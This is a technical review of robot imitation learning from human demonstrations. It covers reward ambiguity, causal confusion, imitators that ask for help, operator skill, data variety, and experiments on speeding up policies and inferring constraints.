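
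No demonstration shows the laptop on the left, so a reward for pouring coffee over it there fits the demonstrations as well as a penalty does.

An operator who makes mistakes in a particular pattern reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues consider an operator who takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta A_\star(s,a))$, where $A_\star$ is zero for the best action and more negative for worse ones, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the operator avoids bad actions. This operator eventually tries every action, and how rarely they choose one shows how much worse it is than the best. Infinite data then determine the reward in every reachable situation, apart from potential shaping and one other change. But if nobody moves the laptop during recording, the scene with the laptop on the left is unreachable, so its reward remains undetermined.

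The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a quick turn spills the coffee 10% of the time. One reward gives −10 for a spill and 0 otherwise, and another gives −1 either way. Both average −1, so no demonstration distinguishes them. With a fuller cup that spills half the time, the averages are −5 and −1. If a slow turn averages −3, it is better than the quick turn under the first reward but worse under the second.

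Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, an indistinguishable reward can have any average value in the new environment. This result requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, because a reward that depends only on the state and the action cannot be shifted between outcomes.

### Aims and mistakes

The analysis above assumes that the learner knows how the operator's mistakes arise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which is everything that turns the person's aims into actions, including biases and errors. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

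An operator who stays 40 centimetres away when moving past the laptop might be very careful with electronics or judging depth badly through a headset. The recordings contain only the combined effect of the operator's intentions and errors.

Without assumptions about the planner, every reward fits every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the observed actions anyway. It is even possible to reverse the aim. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

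$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

In the coffee example, this is an operator who wants to soak the laptop but makes the worst choice for doing so at every step. Recording more scenes doesn't rule out this explanation, because such an operator avoids the laptop wherever it is.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Flipping both signs takes little extra code, so in any reasonable programming language the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. An explanation in which the operator wants nothing and just happens to act this way is about as simple or simpler, because it requires only a description of the behaviour.

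They also conjecture informally that a sensible explanation is much longer, because it has to specify human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than for wine. This is plausible, but the sign-flipping argument is damaging even without it.

Behaviour cloning avoids the problem of separating an operator's aims from their errors by copying both. The problem matters when a robot is supposed to do better than its operator or pursue the operator's aims in a new setting.

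### How far assumptions, varied scenes and questions help

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. A robotics team can build in such assumptions too. It can reasonably assume that a paid operator is trying to do the task and usually chooses actions that help. This rules out the operator who wants to soak the laptop, but it leaves open whether the operator is avoiding electronics or keeping left.

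The obvious remedy is to move the laptop between scenes. If a false rule leads to a different path from the operator's in half of all scenes, it has a probability of $2^{-n}$ of fitting $n$ randomly arranged scenes. After twenty scenes, about one in a million such rules would still fit. This calculation is optimistic, because many false rules differ from the right one only in unusual scenes. For example, "keep liquid away from laptops" and "keep liquid away from electronics" lead to the same path until someone puts a phone on the table.

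Other kinds of feedback can also reduce the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources does this if each provides information the other can't. But they find that most sources leave similar gaps within a single environment, which is a reason to add new scenes before new kinds of feedback.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use questions to find out where more demonstrations are needed. They study a related version of the coffee problem, in which the operator passes the laptop at varying distances. This could mean that the distance is unimportant, or that the operator was busy keeping the cup upright. They model the probability of a path $\tau$ as

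$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\theta_i\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures a feature of the path, such as distance to the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the operator cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention it received. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the path. If attention was near zero, the demonstrations contain almost no information about how much the operator cares.

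Their method works in four steps:

1. It calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with simulated paths that did or didn't take the feature into account.
3. It tells the operator which features are uncertain, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.
4. It fits the reward again, with more weight on the features that each set of demonstrations attended to.

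In simulation and in a user study with a real Franka arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward better than random requests or passive collection. The method would probably miss the ambiguity in the example at the start of this section, though. The operator always passed the laptop on the same side and at about the same distance, so both side and distance would look well specified.

Language models can supply some of the missing assumptions. The system in *Masked IRL* (2025) gives a language model an instruction such as "Carry the cup upright" and asks it which of 19 numbers describing the scene the robot needs to attend to. The prompt in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists eight features of a coffee-carrying task, including the distances to a laptop, a person and an apple. For each feature, the language model judges whether a typical person would expect ignoring it to cause a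 clearly undesirable outcome. Judgements like these are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and what the robot learns depends on the language model's idea of a typical person.

Preference comparisons, in which a person says which of two recorded paths is better, do not solve this problem on their own. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from many comparisons still relied on the wrong features.

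For a narrow task, a sensible operator, deliberately varied scenes and a few questions can probably reduce the possible rules to ones that agree wherever the robot will work. This is much less likely to succeed for a robot that will work in unfamiliar homes. Someone still has to think of which features to vary or ask about, and demonstrations can't show whether a feature matters if it stayed the same in all of them.

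### When the operator knows more than the policy

So far, the operator and the policy have had the same information. But when the operator can see something the robot's cameras can't, like the hidden screw mentioned earlier, copying the operator may not lead to good results. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes earlier work that uses a causal diagram to test whether imitation is possible.

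Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that such a policy can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box contains the prize and always opens that one. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told.

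A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, learns from this data that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both are correct as predictions about the expert. But when the model chooses, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and then treats that choice as if the informed expert had made it. It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

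Their remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, which provides no evidence about its causes. With $\theta$ for the prize's location and $a$ for the chosen box,

$$P(\theta \mid a) = 1 \text{ if } \theta = a, \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac12$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the agent set the action itself. The corrected agent still finds the frog half the time, because no calculation can recover what the expert was told, but when it does, it infers that the prize is in the other box. The deluded model gave the frog a probability of zero, so it has no sensible way to continue after finding it.

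A teleoperated robot could have the same problem if the operator knows which drawer holds the scissors. Every recording would show the operator opening the right drawer without searching.

In longer tasks, the corrected agent learns from the results of its actions and, under broad conditions, comes to behave like the expert. However, the designer has to know the causal structure to make the correction. The delusion does little harm when the observations reveal what the expert knew, so a label on the drawer would solve the problem if it were legible in the camera image.

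### Causal confusion

A policy can also fail because its input includes too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two driving policies trained on the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives them with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The first policy learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. The second has to rely on the view of the road, and drives well.

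Some invented numbers show why ordinary tests miss this. Take a minute of driving at 10 frames a second in which the driver brakes once, for 3 seconds. In each frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" gets two frames wrong, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it:

2 / 600 ≈ 0.3%

The rule matches the driver's actions 99.7% of the time. But when the policy drives alone, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

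*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as the cause of both the braking and the light, which accompanies braking but does not cause it. Robot recordings may contain similar clues, since an arm's joint positions partly reveal its previous command.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the observations in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. The experts were other trained agents. Policies trained with and without the previous action had the same design and demonstrations, and all reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. Those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower held-out error but a worse score.

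They also cite driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent path and the other didn't:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely (±5.7 and ±2.6), so that row is weak evidence by itself. The pattern in Wang and colleagues' comparison is what causal confusion would produce, but it doesn't prove that the policy was copying its own past actions.

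To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then searched for the subset of inputs that contained the real causes of the expert's actions. They did this either by asking the expert what to do in states where the choice of subset most changed the network's action, or by running the network with different subsets in the environment and comparing total scores.

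On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Expert queries also helped there and required far fewer labels than DAgger, but they were ineffective on the Atari games. The method needs inputs that represent the light and the road separately, which raw pixels don't do. It also needs either an available expert or a score for each run, so a team that teaches by demonstration because it can't write a score may have to rely on the expert.

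### An imitator that asks for help

Ambiguity is less dangerous if the agent can notice it and hand over control. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that does this, for a world that never resets after a mistake. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their weights each time the demonstrator acts. At every step, it does the following:

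1. It selects the top models, meaning those whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models ranked at or above them.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any top model gives it.
3. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, while another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The lower value is 0.2 for "left" and 0.1 for "right". These add up to 0.3, so the imitator calls the operator with the remaining probability, 0.7. If both models gave the same probabilities, it would never call. In the coffee example, the two rules would predict the same actions until someone moved the laptop. The imitator would then probably call the operator.

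As long as the true model is among the top ones, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An action that the demonstrator never takes has probability zero in the true model, so its lowest value is zero too. For merely rare events, the guarantee is weaker. If an event has a very small probability $p$ when the demonstrator acts for the first $t$ steps, then the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays on top is at most about

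$$\frac{t^2 s}{(\ln(1/p))^3}, \qquad s = |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the weight the true model had at the start. The bound approaches zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. The true model stays on top throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the chance of asking shrinks towards zero over time, so the imitator doesn't get its safety by asking forever at the same rate.

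A simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients illustrates the method. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 times per run and no client left. Only three steps in eight involve a request, so it asked on about 4% of the steps where it had something to decide.

The bounds are far more pessimistic than this result. The example has 17 actions, 531,441 possible models and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. If all the models start with equal weight, the true one has at most about a 5 in a billion chance of dropping out of the top set. But $s$ is then about $2\times10^{50}$, and for a full run the bound on rare events falls below 1 only if $\ln(1/p)$ exceeds about $6\times10^{19}$, which no real operator could achieve for any event that can happen at all.

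The guarantee also rests on assumptions that are hard to meet with a teleoperated robot:

- The list must contain the true model of the operator. Cohen and colleagues accept that this is often infeasible. If every top model makes the same mistake, the imitator makes it too and doesn't ask.
- The designer must set $\alpha$ well below $w$, which means estimating how likely the true model was before seeing any data. With $\alpha$ set this way, the bounds grow with roughly the fourth power of $1/w$.
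- An action must have the same effect whoever chooses it, and the operator must choose from the same recorded history as the imitator. An operator who can see a hidden screw breaks this condition.
- The set of actions must be finite, so joint angles would have to be rounded into bins.

An operator also has to be ready to choose at any step, and there is no fixed date after which the imitator stops asking. A robot that asks halfway through pouring coffee must be able to stop safely until the operator responds.

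## Experiments on operators, controls and the number of demonstrations

The theorems take the operator's behaviour as given, but a team chooses its operators, control device, rooms, objects and number of episodes. Experimenters can vary one of these while holding the others fixed and measure how the policy's success rate changes.

### Experienced and inexperienced operators

Robomimic, a set of simulated robot tasks and recordings that Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues released in 2021, includes demonstrations from six operators. Two were experienced (labelled "Better"), two adequate ("Okay") and two inexperienced ("Worse"), and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Policies trained on the Better pair's demonstrations succeed more often, but a team hiring operators also needs to know how much extra data would make up for a weaker one.

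Guo, Ren and colleagues reused the recordings to measure this in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026). In the Square task, a robot arm places a square nut on a rod, and in the Can task, it moves a can from a large bin to a smaller one. They trained behaviour-cloning policies on up to 100 demonstrations from the Better pair, the Worse pair or a mixture of the two. They repeated most combinations 12 or 24 times with different random seeds, giving 768 policies for Square and 216 for Can. Each policy ran from the same 100 starting positions for up to 200 simulated seconds. They recorded when it first succeeded in each run, so they could apply any shorter time limit afterwards without retraining.

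Their main measure is the data multiple, the number of Worse demonstrations that do the work of one Better demonstration. To calculate it, they fit a line for each group of operators $g$:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = c_g + \beta \ln N$$

where $s$ is the success rate, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, $c_g$ is the group's intercept and $\beta$ is a slope that both groups share. The Worse line lies to the right of the Better line by $(c_{\text{Better}} - c_{\text{Worse}})/\beta$, and the multiple is $e$ raised to that distance. With one of the seeds the distance was 0.73, which gives $e^{0.73} \approx 2.07$, so the Worse pair's data were worth about half as much.

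Averaged over all seeds, the multiple on Square was 1.55 under robomimic's usual time limit of 25 seconds, with a 95% interval from 1.39 to 1.73. To match 40 Better demonstrations, a team would need

40 × 1.55 = 62 Worse demonstrations

The shared slope is a simplification, because lines for datasets that contained Worse demonstrations were somewhat shallower on average. This difference would make the multiple grow by about 31% (interval 5% to 68%) between 12 and 100 demonstrations.

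### A policy copies its operator's pace

The Worse operators' Square demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long as the Better pair's on average. Of their 100 recordings, 13 ran past the test's 25-second limit, so a policy that copied those perfectly would have failed. When Guo and colleagues extended the limit to 100 seconds, the multiple fell from 1.55 to 1.11. At 200 seconds it was 1.08, and the interval included 1, which would mean no difference.

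The success rates with 100 demonstrations make the reason plain:

| Demonstrations on Square | Success within 25 s | Success within 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| Better pair | 55% | 57% |
| Worse pair | 35% | 52% |

Most policies trained on the Worse pair's data learned the task about as well as the others, but they were slow, as their operators had been. Even when the robot placed the nut after a single grasp, it took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as a policy trained on the Better pair's data. The same ratio in the demonstrations was 1.74. The Worse operators also had to grasp the nut again in about 19% of their demonstrations, compared with 2% for the Better pair. Policies trained on the Worse and Better data did so in 27% and 9% of their runs, respectively.

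A demonstration therefore specifies speed too, whether or not the operator cares about it. Nothing in the recording shows that the operator was slow only because they were new to the controls.

A longer time limit helped much less on Can, where the multiple fell only from 1.88 to 1.61. On a logarithmic scale, that removes about a quarter of the gap, compared with three quarters on Square, so something other than late finishing accounts for most of the difference on Can. Late successes also take more running time. With a 100-second limit on Square, policies trained on 100 Worse demonstrations achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time.

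The learning algorithm can matter as much as the operator. Guo and colleagues also trained diffusion policies, which produce a block of actions by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step. Trained on 100 Worse demonstrations, these policies succeeded in 62% of runs within 25 seconds, compared with 54% for the standard recurrent network trained on 100 Better ones. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differed in other ways, but a team with mediocre recordings might do better to change its algorithm first.

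### The cost of mixing operators

If each demonstration kept its value in a mixed dataset, a set that was half Better and half Worse would need

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/1.55} \approx 1.22$$

times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. In the experiment it needed 13% more than that, with an interval from 6% to 21%. The penalty stayed almost the same at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, which means that late finishing doesn't explain it. On Can it was 9%.

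Guo and colleagues also tested whether sampling could explain the penalty. Robomimic's software draws training examples more often from long recordings, so the Worse pair supplied 66% of the examples in a set where it had recorded half the demonstrations. When the researchers retrained the policies with every demonstration drawn equally often, the penalty was 14%, compared with 15% under the usual sampling in the same experiment.

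On the largest Square datasets, under the 100-second limit, policies trained on 100 Worse demonstrations surprisingly succeeded more often (52% of runs) than policies trained on 50 Better and 50 Worse ones (47%). Even with the two Better operators, policies trained on 40 demonstrations did better when all 40 came from one operator than when they came from both. The difference would raise a success rate of 25% to about 38%.

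One possible cause is that people work at different speeds. Shi and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Guo and colleagues cite, point out that a fast and a slow operator respond to the same observation with different blocks of actions, which destabilises training. Their remedy is to stretch or compress the recordings in time during training. The Square results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The penalty also depended on which operators were paired, and one pairing of a Better and a Worse operator did slightly better than predicted within 25 seconds.

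These results don't justify deleting existing recordings. Adding Worse demonstrations to a Better set raised the success rate in all four of Guo and colleagues' comparisons, although the mixing penalty reduces the gain.

### When a cheaper operator saves money

The multiples lead to a break-even pay ratio, the fraction of an experienced operator's hourly pay below which an inexperienced operator is the cheaper choice. If recording time is the only cost, the ratio is $1/(rm)$, where $r$ is how many times as long a Worse demonstration takes and $m$ is how many of them replace one Better demonstration. For a new Square dataset and a 25-second limit it comes to

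$$\frac{1}{1.93 \times 1.55} \approx 0.33$$

If an experienced operator earned $30 an hour, an inexperienced one would have to earn less than about $10.

The threshold ratio is lower for a team that is adding to existing Better data. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones had the same effect as adding 18.4 Better ones, so $m$ is about 2.2 and the ratio falls to 0.24. With a 100-second limit, the two ratios are 0.47 and 0.35. Training new staff and discarding their failed attempts would lower these ratios. If these added as much time per accepted demonstration as one Better recording takes, the 0.47 would fall to 0.31.

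Pay gaps this wide are probably rare among people doing the same job, so on these numbers experienced operators are usually worth their higher pay. However, the calculation treats skill as fixed. New operators presumably get faster with practice, so a short comparison understates their value.

### More scenes, more tasks or more repetitions

Demonstrations recorded in only one room don't specify what the robot should do in another, however skilled the operator. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tested how much variety in the demonstrations helps, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 runs on real robots. Their demonstrators used hand-held grippers that record their own motion instead of teleoperating a robot, which made it practical to collect data in dozens of places.

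In one task, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. For each task, Lin and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in a single environment. They trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the objects and on various fractions of the recordings, then tested them on eight objects not in the training data. Testers gave points for each step, with a top overall score of 1. A separate experiment varied the environment and kept the object the same.

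The policies scored above 0.8 with 8 training objects and above 0.9 with 32. They had more difficulty with new environments than with new objects. In both experiments, varying the demonstrations helped far more than repeating them. Using all of the recordings per environment instead of half made almost no difference. In the pouring task, using only about 15 demonstrations per bottle lowered performance sharply with 8 bottles but hardly at all with 32.

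Lin and colleagues therefore recommend many environments, each with its own object and about 50 demonstrations. They tried this strategy on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded in about 90% of trials in eight new environments with new objects. The coffee example gives a reason to expect this advantage from varied scenes.

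*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, tests whether demonstrations of other tasks help. A large behaviour model is a single policy trained on many tasks. The institute trained its own on about 1,700 hours of data, which included over 500 tasks it had recorded itself. For comparison, the largest openly available dataset of robots doing tasks in 2026 contains 3,500 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

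The team then trained the model further on one task at a time and compared it with policies trained only on that task. On real robots, evaluators ran each policy 50 times per task and condition without knowing which policy they were watching. In simulation, each policy ran about 200 times.

On the 16 simulated tasks that were already in the 1,700 hours, the broadly trained policy was clearly better than a single-task policy on only 3 under ordinary conditions, but on 10 when the team deliberately moved the conditions away from those in training. So the main benefit of other people's demonstrations on these tasks was robustness to changed conditions. For new tasks, the team reports that a broadly trained policy can match a single-task policy while using a fraction of the demonstrations.

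In one simulated task, the further-trained policy also failed by leaving the robot standing in its starting position in 89 of 200 runs. In another, the robot has to push a coaster to a mug. The operators pushed on the coaster's side in every demonstration, a technique that is sensitive to the height of the hand. Performance on this task was among the weakest in its group.

The time limit also distorted one of the team's results. The robot succeeded at turning a mug upright more often in real runs than in simulation, where a fixed limit cut runs short. When the team applied the same limit to the real runs, the success rate fell to a similar level.

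Work from 2026 also found that some variety is harmful. Guo and colleagues summarise experiments in which Luo and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed and varied how much the demonstrated paths differed in shape. As variety increased, success often rose and then fell. Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to datasets containing several strategies for the same situation. Together with the mixing penalty, this suggests that a team should vary the rooms and objects widely but ask its operators to agree on a method and a pace.

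### Running a policy faster than its operator

Even the best operators usually work more slowly through a control device than with their own hands. In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to recover some of the lost speed after training.

The obvious method is to send the policy's commands to the robot at shorter intervals. The trouble is that the arm lags further behind a fast-moving target than behind a slow one, so it passes through positions that no demonstration contains. Each new block of actions may then disagree with the last, and the arm jerks. SAIL counters this in four ways:

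1. The policy learns the positions that the arm actually reached during the demonstrations, and a stiffer controller follows them closely.
2. Each new block of actions continues the previous one, unless the arm has fallen too far behind for the old plan to be a useful guide.
3. The robot slows down for complicated motions or when the gripper is about to open or close.
4. While the computer works out the next block, the robot continues with the old one.

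The first change is to train on the positions the robot reached, because the gap between commanded and reached positions changes with speed. ALOHA instead stores the leader arms' positions, which are the commanded ones. Training SAIL on commanded positions reduced its success rate on Square by 55%.

Computing time sets an upper limit on speed, because the robot must not run out of actions before the next block arrives. The interval between actions has to be longer than

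$$\frac{\text{delay}}{H^p - H^c}$$

where $H^p$ is the number of actions in a block and $H^c$ is the number that serve to link it to the previous block. With an invented delay of 0.2 seconds and eight remaining actions, the interval must exceed 0.025 seconds. If the operator's actions were 0.1 seconds apart, the robot could run just under four times as fast.

In simulation, SAIL completed a simple lifting task 3.98 times as fast as the demonstrations and succeeded every time. On Square, which needs precision, it was only 1.18 times as fast. The tests on real robots compared SAIL with an ordinary diffusion policy that was simply told to run five times as fast:

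| Task | Speed relative to demonstrations, SAIL | Success, SAIL | Success, ordinary policy sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 1.8× | 40% | 10% |
| Wiping a board | 3.3× | 70% | 90% |
| Baking | 2.5× | 100% | 90% |
| Folding cloth | 2.2× | 30% | 10% |
| Plating fruit | 2.7× | 80% | 60% |
| Packing chicken | 2.3× | 90% | 40% |
| Serving with two arms | 2.4× | 70% | 40% |

Each figure comes from ten trials, so a difference of one or two successes means little. The comparison also has no runs at normal speed, so it can't show how many failures the extra speed caused. The paper's headline figure for real robots, a 3.2-fold speed-up, comes from wiping, the one task on which SAIL succeeded less often than the crude method. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the stiff controller couldn't handle sustained contact at high speed.

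SAIL runs a slow method quickly, which is useful in a factory. It doesn't supply a skill that requires speed, such as tossing an object into a bin, if the operator could never perform it. In the simulated Can task, the faster arm sometimes threw the can out of the workspace because the slow demonstrations never included that much momentum.

### Touch and movements within the hand

People do poorly at some tasks through a control device that they can do easily with their own hands. The best-documented example here is turning a small object in the fingers.

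Kuang, Manso and Vogiatzis (2025), in *Goal-based Self-Adaptive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked a person to use a simulated robot hand to turn a block to a given orientation and keep it there. A Leap Motion controller tracked the person's bare hand, and the simulated hand copied its joint movements. The researchers kept 200 demonstrations in which the person held the goal orientation for more than five time steps.

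Even in these successes, the block was in the right orientation for only 24% of the episode on average, compared with 85% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which tries actions and keeps those that earn reward. Most of the demonstrations involved small rotations, and very few involved large ones. Keeping only successes probably makes this imbalance worse, because an operator who struggles with the controls succeeds mainly on the easy goals.

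The demonstrations eventually held the learner back. Two methods that combined them with reinforcement learning improved faster in the middle of training but finished below reinforcement learning alone. Kuang and colleagues' own method caught up by adding the agent's better attempts to the demonstrations, which is one of several ways practice can help a policy outperform its operator.

They blame the basic tracker, which gave the person little feedback, and mention sensor gloves and virtual reality as better options. But better equipment may not be enough. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) used a sensor glove, a position tracker and a VR headset to control a simulated hand with 24 joints. People used this set-up to demonstrate moving a ball, opening a latched door and hammering a nail.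 The researchers found it hard to collect human demonstrations of turning a pen within the hand because the operator could feel nothing, so they used a trained agent to demonstrate that task.

The contrast between the pen and the other tasks suggests that sight can replace touch when the hand holds an object firmly. But people normally rely on feeling in their fingertips to let an object slip and catch it again, and a camera view can't replace that feeling.

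Fine force control raises a similar problem, although these experiments provide less evidence about it. According to Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues, teams often use a soft controller during teleoperation to make the arm pleasant to steer. This lets the arm stray from the operator's commands, and the recorded commands may work properly only with the same controller at the same speed.

### Twenty-five demonstrations of hammering

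When the operator can do the task at all, a few demonstrations can save a lot of training. In Rajeswaran and colleagues' hammering task, the simulated hand had to pick up a hammer and drive a nail fully into a board. The nail's position varied, and friction of up to 15 newtons resisted it.

Reinforcement learning failed completely when the only reward was for a nail fully in the board. An untrained hand that moves at random never gets that far, so it never earns anything to learn from. Engineers can add smaller rewards for steps along the way, which is called reward shaping. With carefully shaped rewards, the hand learned the task in 448 rounds of practice. Each round consisted of 200 attempts of 2 seconds, which makes

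448 × 200 × 2 s ≈ 50 hours

With 25 demonstrations and a reward only for driving the nail all the way in, training took 55 rounds, or 6.1 hours of simulated robot time, to reach a 90% success rate. The hours exclude the time people spent on the demonstrations.

After behaviour cloning alone, the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used the cloned policy as a starting point for reinforcement learning and kept a second term in the training that pulled the hand towards the demonstrated actions. The weight of that term shrank by 5% each round, to about 6% of its initial value after 55 rounds. They also added small random movements to the motors during the demonstrations, a form of the noise injection that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues later analysed.

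The demonstrations also improved technique. The hand trained with shaped rewards held the hammer in an unnatural grip, while the one trained with demonstrations moved much more like a person's. Rajeswaran and colleagues judged this from video and write that such quality is hard to measure. On the ball task they measured robustness, and the policy trained with demonstrations worked much better when the object's size and weight changed. In the hammer task, the reward defined the result, a nail in the board, and the demonstrations supplied a sensible way to achieve it, which nobody had managed to write into the shaped reward.

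*Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a follow-up on real robot hands, found a smaller gain. Twenty demonstrations per task, recorded by guiding the robot's fingers by hand, halved the learning time. The paper describes these demonstrations as slow and suboptimal.

### Why robots usually learn to walk in simulation

Almost every company that makes humanoid robots teaches them to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator, according to Understanding AI. The company Figure, for example, had a virtual copy of its robot attempt to walk millions of times, then installed the resulting policy on the real robot, which was able to walk. Figure said a few hours of computing produced years of simulated experience.

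Walking suits this approach for reasons that don't apply to hammering. Even among clumsy early attempts, the robot can stay up a little longer or travel a little further in one than in the last, so the learner can improve from the start. A simulator can also prepare the robot for real ground by generating thousands of different terrains. Demonstration is less useful for walking because people have no practical way to control a robot's balance joint by joint.

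Manipulation involves more complicated contact with objects, which simulators reproduce less faithfully. Understanding AI attributes the awkward hammer grip partly to imperfectly simulated friction, which allowed a hold that probably wouldn't work in reality. The gap between simulation and reality may be narrowing. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated manipulation in 94,200 scenes, and the resulting policy worked on a real robot for several tasks with rigid objects, such as putting an apple on a plate. They left cloth, food and tight insertions as open problems.

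### How far the results carry

The figure of 1.55 comes from two Better operators and two Worse ones. Guo and colleagues' intervals cover random variation in training but not variation between operators. On Square, one Worse operator needed 2.53 times as many demonstrations as the average Better operator, and the other needed 1.41 times as many. One Okay operator needed 1.58 times as many, so that person's demonstrations were less useful than one Worse operator's. Each estimate uses only three training runs, but together they suggest that the labels are a crude guide to how useful an operator's demonstrations are.

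Two tasks are also too few to show how often slowness is the main problem, especially since the results differed between Square and Can. In both tasks, the policies received the exact positions of the objects, while a working robot has to find them in camera images.

The studies with real robots have other gaps. Lin and colleagues varied scenes on a large scale, but their demonstrators used hand-held grippers rather than a teleoperation device. The Toyota team's statistics don't account for chance variation between training runs, which Guo and colleagues could average over because runs are easy to repeat in simulation.

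The evidence is weakest for control devices. Neither Kuang and colleagues nor Rajeswaran and colleagues had the same people repeat a task with and without a sense of touch. The lack of touch is a reasonable explanation for their results, but it relies on comparing different tasks and equipment, all in simulation.

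## Experiments on teaching an agent what to avoid

An operator who always steers the coffee around the laptop never shows the robot a spill. But the recordings also lack many harmless movements that the operator had no reason to make, and behaviour cloning doesn't distinguish these from the movements the operator avoided on purpose. To teach the robot that spilling is forbidden, a team can use an algorithm that infers which missing movements were probably avoided on purpose, record examples of bad behaviour, teach the robot to refuse or stop, or write the rule down and train the policy to obey it.

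### Inferring a prohibition from what operators avoid

An absence is informative if the agent would otherwise have been likely to do the missing thing. Suppose a robot that only wanted to reach its goal quickly would cross a certain part of the table in 60% of runs. If nothing is wrong with that part of the table, the probability that ten independent demonstrations all avoid it is

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

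or about one in ten thousand. If that part is off limits, the probability is 1. A far corner that the robot would cross in only 2% of runs is different. Ten demonstrations would all miss it 82% of the time anyway, so there is little reason to suspect a rule.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this reasoning. The engineer supplies the reward function, and the algorithm looks for constraints, which are states, actions or features that the demonstrator has to avoid. It assumes that the demonstrator takes a path $\xi$ with probability

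$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the path's total reward and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible paths. Forbidding something removes the paths that contain it, so $Z$ shrinks and every remaining path becomes more probable. If the removed paths had a combined probability of $p$, then $N$ demonstrations that avoid them become $(1-p)^{-N}$ times as likely. With $p = 0.6$ and $N = 10$, that is about 9,500 times.

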